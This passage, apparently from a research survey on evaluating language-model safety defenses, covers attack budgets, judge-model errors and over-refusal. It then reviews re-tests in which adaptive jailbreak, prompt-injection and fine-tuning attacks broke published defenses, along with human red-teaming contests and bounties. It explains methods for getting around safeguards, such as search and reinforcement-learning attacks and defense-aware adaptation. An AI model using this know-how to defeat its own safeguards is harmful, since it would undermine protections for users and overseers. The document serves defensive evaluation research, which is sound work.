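Authors could report 2%, 19% or 75% from the same experiment, and all three would be correct. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want authors to choose the budgets before the test and report the result for every budget, so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterward. They also ask authors to report confidence intervals and their rule for handling attacks that succeed early.

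The formula can't estimate the attack's success rate for budgets larger than the one tested. If all 100 attempts fail, it gives 0% for every budget up to 100, but the defense may still be weak. An attack that works once in 200 independent tries would fail 100 times in a row about 61% of the time, and an attacker with 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed. The formula also treats the attempts as interchangeable. An attacker who learns from each reply makes better attempts later, so a tester should run that kind of attack in order and record when it first succeeds.

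Attacks require computing as well as attempts. Beyer and colleagues distinguish many-trial attacks, which send prompt after prompt until one works, from single-trial attacks, which do their computing first and then test only the finished prompt. A company might notice someone sending hundreds of nearly identical prompts, but it won't notice computing that an attacker does elsewhere. Beyer and colleagues ask authors to treat the two types separately and to compare attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. They accept several units for the budget, including queries, processor time, money and arithmetic operations.

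The same approach works for human attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which describes how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, plots the harmful requests each tester gets fulfilled against the time they spend. Each curve shows whether a safeguard delays people by minutes or by weeks.

### Whether to limit the attacker's budget

Reporting a budget is less controversial than deciding how large it should be. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, rather than how hard it is to break. They accept that some real security depends on how much computation an attack requires. Good encryption, for example, can't be broken by brute force with current technology. But a defense that a rented cluster of processors can break in 24 hours doesn't offer that protection,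 and they don't think it should get credit for the delay.

Limbach and colleagues object that this approach requires "unrealistic amounts of compute". They also consider attacks designed by hand for each defense impractical at scale, because someone has to repeat the work for every new target. They prefer an "adapting" attack, a program that adjusts itself using the target's replies and needs no redesign. In their main comparison, they gave nearly every attack 512 replies from the target model per harmful request.

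There is little evidence for the complaint about computing. Limbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could "only guess" at parts of the attack's performance, and that Nasr and colleagues published neither their code nor exact efficiency figures. The figures Nasr and colleagues do give aren't enormous. Their search attack made at most 800 queries per scenario, and its success rate mostly leveled off after 100 to 200. That is about the same scale as the 512 replies in the other paper.

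The attacks required more than queries, however. The search attack used a large commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting to write each new candidate. Another attack involved training a proprietary model that outsiders can't obtain. Limbach and colleagues have a stronger case when they complain about expert labor and access, which most research groups lack, than about the number of attempts.

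The two sides also want the measurement for different purposes. Nasr and colleagues test whether a claim of robustness is true, so a single successful attack matters even if it took a lot of resources. Limbach and colleagues want to compare many defenses and estimate practical risk, so an attack that takes weeks to prepare for each defense isn't much use to them. Like Nasr and colleagues, they want attacks that keep improving with more computing, because these come closer to the model's worst case.

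Results at several budgets can serve both purposes. For example, Nasr and colleagues tested a prompt-injection defense called MELON on the model GPT-5 Mini. Their search attack succeeded in 71% of scenarios, compared with 75% without an added defense. Among scenarios where the attack succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 58 to 110. MELON therefore did little to stop this attacker, but it may have slowed the attack. A company might value the delay, though 110 queries is still a small obstacle.

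For a paper that claims robustness, the results at the largest budget should count most, because an attacker may need that budget only once to attack many targets. The attack program that Limbach and colleagues built can be trained on one model and then used on others without more training, although it works less well when the models differ greatly in robustness. A low success rate at a small budget is still worth reporting, as long as the paper describes it as resistance to attackers with that budget. If the success rate is still climbing when the test ends, the defense's robustness is still unknown.

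### Attempts by hand and access for outsiders

Nasr and colleagues advise academic authors to spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand. An automated attack can fail because of a bug, a poor scoring rule or an unsuitable search method, and a person working by hand has none of these problems. People can also notice gaps in the reasoning behind a defense that no scoring rule would reveal. When Nasr and colleagues gave the same scenarios to contest participants and the search program, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them and the program succeeded in 69%.

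Their advice doesn't say how much time is enough, so an author could satisfy it with an afternoon of testing. Authors could fix this by reporting the hours testers spent and what they achieved in that time, as the cost curves in the example safety case suggest. In the same safety case, the developer gives its testers at least the resources it expects novice attackers to have. Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard for companies, which they say should give human testers the details of every defense in the system.

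Nasr and colleagues also want authors to make a defense easy for others to attack, by publishing the code and providing a simple way to enter a prompt and see the reply. Outsiders can then correct a faulty evaluation, as with image classifiers. AISI recommends that third parties, such as red-teaming organizations or platforms that pay people for finding flaws, also be involved before release, either gathering the evidence or assessing what the developer has gathered.

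A public service doesn't guarantee access. Limbach and colleagues report that OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had research access for red-teaming. They also decided not to attack Anthropic's models, for similar reasons. An endpoint therefore meets this requirement only if its owner permits attacks on it. The owner should also state which version is running. Otherwise, an attack may fail only because the model has changed since publication.

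Papers that break defenses ought to meet the same standard by releasing their attacks. Nasr and colleagues didn't release theirs, so a defender can't run them on a new method, and Limbach and colleagues had to leave them out of their experiments.

### Checking the judge model

Attacks guided by a judge model's score are especially likely to find the judge's mistakes. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an automated attacker learned to raise its score with repetitive text that revealed nothing about the defense. They advise testers to choose a score that closely matches real success and to read what the attack produces.

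Beyer and colleagues say that authors should report results from more than one widely used judge, publish the exact setup, and read about 100 replies themselves to confirm that the judge still works on their method. This check is needed because a defense can change the style of a model's replies so much that they no longer resemble anything in the judge's training data. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found that the judges' results differed by up to 25% for particular attacks.

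A judge's false alarms matter more when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a defense that produces 100 harmless replies to a request has a 63% chance of appearing broken. Beyer and colleagues therefore ask researchers who run many-trial attacks to account for the judge's false alarms and, wherever possible, to check apparent successes by hand.

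Limbach and colleagues use a correction that requires less reading. They have a person check a random sample of the replies that the judge flagged, and calculate the share p that really are harmful. If the judge flagged K replies to a particular request, the estimated chance that at least one is a real success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With two flagged replies and p = 0.5, the chance that at least one is actually harmful is 75%, whereas an uncorrected count would record a certain success. The correction assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but a judge that misinterprets a request may well make the same mistake each time. The correction also does not account for harmful replies that the judge missed.

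### Measuring usefulness and over-refusal

Like classifier papers, defense papers need to report performance in ordinary use, so that a method can't look robust just by refusing everything. Nasr and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which a model works with tools such as email and a calendar. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the tasks without an added defense, but only 39% with PIGuard, a filter that looks for prompt injections. PIGuard also had some of the lowest attack success rates in the study, including 71% on this model, so a reader who saw only the attack results would consider it one of the better defenses. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its small advantage would remain if someone adjusted the filter to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

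Task scores can miss over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model may do as well as before on mathematics and still decline to explain how to stab a balloon. Beyer and colleagues found that many defense papers report ability tests but no over-refusal test, and they want authors to always report over-refusal alongside robustness. The test questions have to be clearly harmless. One existing collection includes a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs, and a developer may want the model to refuse it.

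Ulurmak and Kurban also propose reporting the delay and extra computation that a defense adds. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time to see whether it takes the same actions without the user's request. Outside academic research, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that AI companies report how often their safeguards block harmless prompts and how easily people can get around the safeguards.

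### Whether authors can meet these requirements

One objection is that authors are bad at attacking their own defenses. They may lack experience in attacking models, and they have the same weak incentives as researchers who proposed classifier defenses. Nasr and colleagues reply that the people who propose a defense are often in the best position to find its weaknesses, which can be true even if the objection is also right.

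It is easier to judge how hard authors searched for a successful attack if they also run the same attack on the model without the defense, as Nasr and colleagues did. Their search attack succeeded in 75% to 100% of scenarios on models with no added defense, so the attack was clearly capable. If an attack also fails on the undefended model, its failure against the defended one is no evidence of robustness. This check can't show that the attack was tailored well to the defense, which is why Nasr and colleagues also want outsiders to have access. But outsiders may never take an interest in a particular paper. Only AISI's recommendation brings in third parties before anyone relies on the result, and a company can pay for that more easily than a university group can.

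The other objection is that the tests require too much computation. Beyer and colleagues discuss this at length, although they want stricter tests. Even PAIR, which needs less computation than GCG, takes up to 60 replies each from the target and the attacking model for every harmful request. At 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply, that is up to 60,000 runs of a model, because a model runs once for every token it writes. Larger test sets multiply this computation and could shut out groups with little money.

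Beyer and colleagues ask for larger test sets, because small ones give imprecise results. If an attack breaks 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. If it breaks 3 of 100, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A larger test set would narrow these intervals, but the result would still be only a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate.

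A group with a limited budget should therefore usually improve its attack before adding more requests. Beyer and colleagues note that other researchers convincingly demonstrated the power of adaptive attacks with only 50 requests. If a tailored attack breaks 45 of 50, the confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 78% to 97%, which is precise enough to reject a claim of robustness. Large samples matter more when comparing two methods with similar results.

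Several of the other requirements take little work. An over-refusal test needs only one reply per question, and an author can read 100 replies to check a judge in hours. Reporting results at smaller budgets takes no new attack runs if the authors kept a record of each attempt. Beyer and colleagues also point out that shortcuts mostly pass work on to other researchers. When a paper uses its own selection of requests and an undocumented setup, everyone who later wants a fair comparison has to run the older methods again.

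Expert labor remains the hardest requirement to reduce. A small group may have no one who can design a good attack, and Limbach and colleagues are right that the work doesn't transfer easily from one defense to the next. Such a group can still publish its defense if it limits its claims to the attacks it tried.

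## Experiments that re-tested published defenses

Since 2024, several research groups have tested published language-model defenses with attacks designed for them and compared the results with the original claims. Most of the defenses did much worse in the new tests. Some of these experiments changed only the attack, but others also changed the model, the test set or the attacker's access, so the attack alone may not explain their results.

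### Twelve defenses in one study

Nasr and colleagues chose 12 recent defenses that work in different ways. Three train the model to resist attacks, three add protective text to its input, four use a separate filter, and two depend on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. The sample isn't random, so the results don't show what share of all published defenses would fail.

The selection also left out a family of defenses that would probably have held. In these systems, the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so instructions hidden in that material can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped them because their attack was bound to fail in most of the test scenarios. They add that such defenses suit only some tasks and make a system noticeably less useful. Those limits are a good reason to want other defenses too, but the finding that all 12 defenses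 broke is less sweeping because of the omission.

For each defense, the researchers picked the attacks they expected to work best. They had a human contest, a search program, a gradient attack, and a reinforcement-learning attack, in which a model writes attacks and learns from the ones that score well. They mostly kept each original paper's benchmark, so the success rates for different defenses often measure different things. However, eight of the 12 defenses share a test of 80 prompt-injection scenarios from AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues ran both AgentDojo's own fixed attack and their search attack on these scenarios. Meta SecAlign is a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The other rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

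| Defense | Method | Fixed attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Protective text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Protective text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% |

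Meta SecAlign is a defense that relies on training, and its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo. Against ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which lacks this training, the fixed attack succeeded in 35% of scenarios and the search attack succeeded in all of them. The training removed most of the model's weakness to the fixed attack but almost none of its weakness to the search attack. It did slow the search, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

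The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case against the other two trained defenses, StruQ and Circuit Breakers. StruQ trains a model to keep instructions apart from data. Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, and was tested on HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to those of early image classifiers trained on a fixed set of altered images rather than on new ones generated throughout training.

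Other groups have reached similar results for StruQ. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-test in which an adaptive attack on StruQ succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases. In the same re-test, StruQ's successor SecAlign failed in 88% of cases on one benchmark and 46% on another, so a defense's measured failure rate can nearly double with the choice of benchmark.

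Three defenses add protective text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither did much to stop even the fixed attack. RPO uses an automated search to find text that blocks known jailbreaks, but this protection didn't carry over to new ones. Two different attacks broke it on HarmBench, with success rates of 96% and 98%.

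The choice of model can hide such failures. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in all 80 scenarios without any defense, so a paper that tested on this model could have reported a 0% attack success rate for any defense, including one that did nothing. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* reports the same problem with two well-known lists of harmful requests. Its undefended models complied with only 0.7% and 2.2% of the requests, so the paper set both lists aside because they left almost no room for a defense to improve the results.

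The best evidence for Spotlighting also comes from GPT-5 Mini. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defense and 47% with Spotlighting. Chance is unlikely to explain a 28-point difference over 80 scenarios, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that protective text adds no robustness. They expect a bigger search budget would break this model as well, but they didn't test that.

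**Filters.** The four filters are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, and developers trained at least three of them on known attacks. After each attempt, the search program received the filter's verdict and confidence score. An outsider would usually get less feedback, so the rates in the table may overstate what a customer of a protected product could achieve. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attackers.

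Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text presumably contains an injection. The original paper reported almost no missed attacks, even against GCG and some attacks it described as adaptive, but its adaptive attacks were too weak. In a re-test with a reinforcement-learning attack, the protected model switched to the attacker's task and did it with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

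### How much knowledge of the defense adds

MELON runs the model twice, replacing the user's request with a dummy request in the second run, and it depends on keeping the dummy request secret. Nasr and colleagues attacked it using Llama 3.3 70B. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 23% of scenarios. The search program succeeded in 76% without information about MELON, and in 95% when given the details of the paper and code.

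Against MELON, a stronger search added 53 percentage points to the attack success rate, and knowledge of the defense added 19. The second gain was smaller, but it cut the share of scenarios in which MELON held from 24% to 5%. The comparison covers one defense on one model, and Nasr and colleagues say that the search program's results vary a lot between runs.

The attacker's knowledge made a bigger difference in an earlier experiment. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They used 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark and gave the attacker white-box access. Every defense failed in more than half the cases. For two of the defenses, they also ran an attack optimized against the undefended agent, which shows what adaptation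 added. One of the two is a perplexity filter, which rejects text that looks like gibberish, and the other paraphrases untrusted text before the agent reads it.

| Defense | Model | Attack not adapted to the defense | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 95% |
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna 7B | 53% | 79% |
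| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Both defenses target the kind of strings that GCG produces, and the unadapted attack was a version of GCG. Unsurprisingly, adaptation mattered more here than for MELON, where the search program wrote ordinary sentences. An attack that a defense was built to stop is a particularly poor test of that defense. The results for a trained detector are similar. It caught 61% of the original injections, but after the attack was adapted to it, it caught only 1% on one agent and 10% on the other.

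Zhan and colleagues also found that a low attack success rate can overstate how well a defense works. Prompt Sandwiching's rate on Vicuna was low partly because the agent more often produced invalid output, such as repetitive text, and so failed to carry out anyone's instructions. The study is limited because the researchers used two small, old models, tested each defense alone, and didn't measure ordinary usefulness. They also point out that the adapted attacks did better against defended agents than the original injections did against undefended agents (56% on Vicuna and 9% on Llama). That doesn't mean the defenses made the agents more vulnerable, because the adapted attacks were optimized and the original injections were fixed.

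*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* measures how much feedback helps an attacker, separately from knowledge. With the layered defense in place, fixed prompts got harmful replies to 11 of 100 requests. An attack program that wrote new prompts but never saw the replies succeeded on 41, and one that saw them succeeded on 48. On the undefended model, the figures were 33, 70 and 72. Most of the increase therefore came from writing new prompts rather than from seeing the replies. The defense reduced the success of all three attacks, but testing it with fixed prompts alone would have greatly overstated its protection.

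A re-test can also use a weak attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a group of defenses with existing programs that revise their injections after each reply. Averaged across the defenses, the worst result rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% on one small model, and by only 11.5 points on another. Most of the increases that Nasr and colleagues found were much larger. The two studies used different defenses, models and attacks, so the gap doesn't prove that defenses improved in the meantime.

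None of these experiments shows how hard it would be for a real attacker to break a defense. Spotlighting raised the median number of queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 13 to 14, which suggests that it adds almost no difficulty once somebody has built the attack program. But the query count excludes the work of building that program, and the attackers in these studies had several advantages that a criminal might lack.

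### Faults in the tests of Circuit Breakers and JBShield

Circuit Breakers had already failed one re-test in July 2024, soon after publication. Its developers had tested it against an attack that altered the numerical form of the model's input instead of the text, and reported attack success rates of 15.7% on a version of Mistral 7B and 9.6% on a version of Llama 3 8B. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) raised both rates to 100% with three small changes to the attack and no further tuning.

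The changes exposed three faults in the original test:

- **The attack was badly tuned.** Its results depended heavily on a single setting.
- **The starting point was unsuitable.** Even when the attack worked at first, the model soon lapsed into repeating a meaningless string.
- **The test judged too few replies.** Schwinn and Geisler collected 20 replies for each harmful request during the attack and counted it as a success if any of them was harmful.

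Fixing the first two faults raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%, and the rest of the increase came from collecting more replies. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) provides further evidence that one reply isn't enough. It collected ten replies to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five, those replies received both the lowest and the highest possible harm scores.

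Schwinn and Geisler read 20 replies from each model to check for false alarms by the judge model. They found one, but the attack had succeeded in other replies to the same request. Among 20 replies that the judge had passed as safe, they found three that were harmful.

An attacker can alter the numerical input only with access to the model's weights, so this result is weak evidence about a chatbot that people use through a website. Schwinn and Geisler suggest using the attack as a sanity check. It can change the input without limit, much like repainting a whole image, so a success rate of 9.6% should have made the developers suspect that their own attack was flawed. Schwinn and Geisler's attack also reached 100% on three ordinary chat models. At that stage, Circuit Breakers might still have been useful against attackers who could only write text, but in 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke it on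 HarmBench with text alone.

JBShield, a more recent defense, looks for two signals in a model's internal activity, one linked to harmful content and one to jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. Its developers ran an adaptive attack and reported that it never succeeded on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield* that the original paper doesn't describe that attack in detail, and they found no public code for it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the attack failed only because it was weak.

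Derya and Sunar needed several tries. Their first attack succeeded in at most 6.1% of cases, which would have seemed to confirm the original claim if they had stopped there. A better objective raised the rate to 53.4% against JBShield's detector. Against another part of JBShield, which adjusts the model's internal activity instead of blocking the prompt, the rate reached 30.7%.

The 53.4% success rate covers only the 88 requests, out of 100, for which the attack program produced a candidate prompt. The attack succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests, so the corrected rate is 47%. That is still far from zero, but the correction shows that re-tests need as much checking as the original papers.

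### Safeguards meant to survive further training

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further and remove its safety training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested two safeguards designed to survive this, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise is meant to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful material. TAR simulates an attacker's further training while training the model, with the aim of making such attacks fail. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker trained it on up to 10,000 examples. TAR's developers had claimed resistance to up to 5,000 training steps.

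Most of the re-test used the developers' own models and attack settings. For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues only shuffled the training examples, then ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates tested, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one without the safeguard. The original code had switched off shuffling, so every run gave the same result and the developers couldn't see how much the results depended on chance.

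TAR failed in the same way. It is supposed to lower a model's score on a multiple-choice test about dangerous biology to about 25%, the level of random guessing. According to the original paper, two of three attacks restored none of the lost knowledge and one raised the score to about 45%. But an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the model from the best run. In five runs each, all three attacks raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the model's score before TAR.

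Qi and colleagues found other faults. An early version of TAR scored 25% with the questions in plain text but over 45% with them in the model's normal chat format, so the model still had much of the knowledge before any attack. TAR's developers separately found a problem in their training data and released a second version without this weakness. But the second version often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original model did.

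*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, had disclosed part of the problem in an appendix. The method is very sensitive to the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The safeguard survived three passes through the attacker's data with one seed but failed after one pass with another, and the main results used only one seed. The appendix also describes a stronger attack that defeats the method.

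Later work has confirmed that the choice of seed can change which method looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with another method, BECON, after the same attack, using a harm score where lower is safer. On the first seed, RepNoise scored 15.7 and BECON scored 27.5. On the next two seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed near 24.6.

TAR's published claim is now more modest. Tamirisa et al. (2025) say in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that TAR withstands "hundreds of steps" of further training. Qi and colleagues had recommended limited claims of this sort, giving the example of a burglary rating that certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

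Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM with two simple attacks that involve no further training. SEAM is meant to ruin a model if someone trains it to be harmful. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM, the attacks raised success rates from 2% or less to between 73% and 96% on three lists of harmful requests. The original evaluations assumed that attackers would teach the model something new, but the model already had the knowledge.

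TAR did better. On one list, the attack succeeded on 26% of requests, compared with 85% for the same model without a safeguard. The results on HarmBench are less clear, because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same attack. Each request was also attacked 96 times, with any success counted, while the 29% rate without an attack came from a single try, so some of the increase may come from repetition. For SEAM, though, ten well-chosen attempts did nearly as well as all 96.

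*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful training is an incomplete test for a model whose weights are public. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) took another approach, leaving dangerous material out of the model's original training data. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls this the biggest advance so far, but says the barriers to getting around such safeguards remain very low.

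### Defenses that held up

The defenses that most clearly withstood re-testing enforce their rules outside the language model. Progent, for example, checks every action an agent tries to take against a list of permissions and blocks any action the list forbids, however persuasive the injected instruction. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on part of AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and ran the experiment three times. The standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded in 2.6%.

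The result is encouraging, but the adaptive attack was probably weak. An attacker who knows the defense can still use the standard attack, so the best attacker's success rate can't be lower than 4.2%. If the attacker uses the better attack for each of the three applications tested, the average is about 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their changes made the injection less persuasive to the agent. They could have tested this by running the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, but they didn't include that comparison. They acknowledge that they tried only one kind of adaptive attack, on a weak model. They also work for a company that builds security tools of this type.

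Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. In one of the three applications, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the security result depends on the other two.

Progent's developers had reported similar figures for their own adaptive attacks, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, using the stronger model GPT-4o. CaMeL, a related system of the kind that Nasr and colleagues left out, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack without a successful injection that its threat model covers, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Its developers also showed that it can leak information indirectly. Narisetty and colleagues say that nobody has yet given systems like these the broad, independent testing that broke the earlier defenses.

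Ordinary code also did well in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which used a program that kept changing its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Of the nine defense setups tested, every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Filtering secrets is easier than filtering harmful advice, because the developer knows in advance which secrets to look for.

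Derya and Sunar also proposed a replacement for JBShield. Their best adaptive attack on the replacement succeeded in only 7% of cases and took 13 times as much computing as their attack on JBShield. The test is more convincing than most because they had just broken a similar defense, but it isn't independent.

Safety training that has survived an independent adaptive attack is much harder to find. One reason is that developers of new methods often don't have a working attack to report. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, claims robustness only to fixed attacks. Its developers tried a published adaptive attack program, but in most setups it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They left the runs out of their results rather than report an attack success rate of zero, and wrote that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

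The newest commercial models offer some evidence of partial progress. Narisetty and colleagues cite an adaptive test of prompt injection against coding agents using Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested several newer models in November 2026. The most robust, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send 150 queries, and 66% at the largest budget tested.

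## Human red-teaming and access to the defended model

Most of these re-tests relied on attack programs. People often succeed where programs fail, partly because they can hold a conversation and drop an approach that isn't working. But human effort is expensive and hard to measure, and outsiders can contribute only if they have access to the defended model.

### People compared with attack programs

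*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defenses built on Llama 3 8B against experienced red teamers from the data company Scale AI. For each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, one person had 30 minutes to get an answer through an ordinary chat window. If that person got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and a third person tried if the reviewer rejected it. A jailbreak counted only if GPT-4o also classified the reply as harmful.

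Li and colleagues also ran six generic automated attacks, with default settings, on three of the defenses. In the "all six programs" column, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| Defense | People | All six programs | Best single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | Not run | 0% (developers' figure) |

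Automated attacks were a poor guide to which defense was stronger. CYGNET did better than Circuit Breakers against them, but human red-teamers broke CYGNET more often.

These figures don't isolate the effect of human skill, and Li and colleagues warn against reading the table as a one-to-one comparison. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message, while every program had to succeed with a single message. A program that could hold a conversation might have closed part of the gap. The researchers knew of one, but its developers hadn't yet released the code.

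Li and colleagues also limited people by time but programs by steps or computation, and the human work cost orders of magnitude more. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense. A real attacker could spend far longer, and would probably care about a few requests rather than 240.

The red teamers' expertise also matters. In a separate test, they tried to recover dangerous biology knowledge from a model whose developers had tried to remove it. They had no technical training in the subject and struggled to succeed within the 30-minute limit, so Li and colleagues dropped it and stopped after 240 hours in total. The red teamers got answers to 51% of 43 questions, compared with 26% for the six programs together, though biologists might have done better.

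The red teamers' comments described usability problems that a success rate doesn't measure. One reported that a defense could produce gibberish in response to a question as general as what doctors do. Another said they wouldn't want to use any of the defended models. Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, for others to study.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues held a contest that gave people and a program some of the same scenarios. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. They saw the user's task, the attacker's goal, and a live record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The organizers hid the models' names and didn't tell participants whether a defense was running. Participants had to adapt to what they saw rather than to a published design, so their successes are stronger evidence against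 the defenses.

On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the participants collectively succeeded in 100% and the search program in 69%. But only three individuals attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

A crowd's size gives it an advantage that has little to do with individual skill. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will. The program had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that it would do considerably better with repeated runs. The contest is therefore good evidence that hundreds of people find attacks that one run of a program misses, but much weaker evidence that a typical expert beats the program.

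The share of submissions that succeed can also be misleading. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the filter PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that only blocks suspicious text shouldn't make attacks easier, so the difference presumably reflects who submitted attacks and how often. Nasr and colleagues note that beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly can dominate such averages.

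### Anthropic's bounties and public demonstration

Anthropic has repeatedly tested its constitutional classifiers against human attackers since 2024. These classifiers are separate models that check a language model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The company's main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a subject.

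*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty program to red-team a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. It described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and participants' own reports that the group spent 4,720 hours red-teaming, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

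Anthropic paid out $95,000, but none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The highest-scoring attempts mostly exploited the grading system, with long or reworded answers that Sharma and colleagues considered much less useful than their scores suggested. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifier, although a real attacker could have exploited the fault too.

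The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so few companies could have deployed it. The blogger Simon Willison objected that an attack answering only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Nine reports did contain answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four people passed them in the last two days, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody broke the system.

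Anthropic paid the four participants a total of $55,000. It points out that participants had two advantages over real attackers. They could learn from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses.

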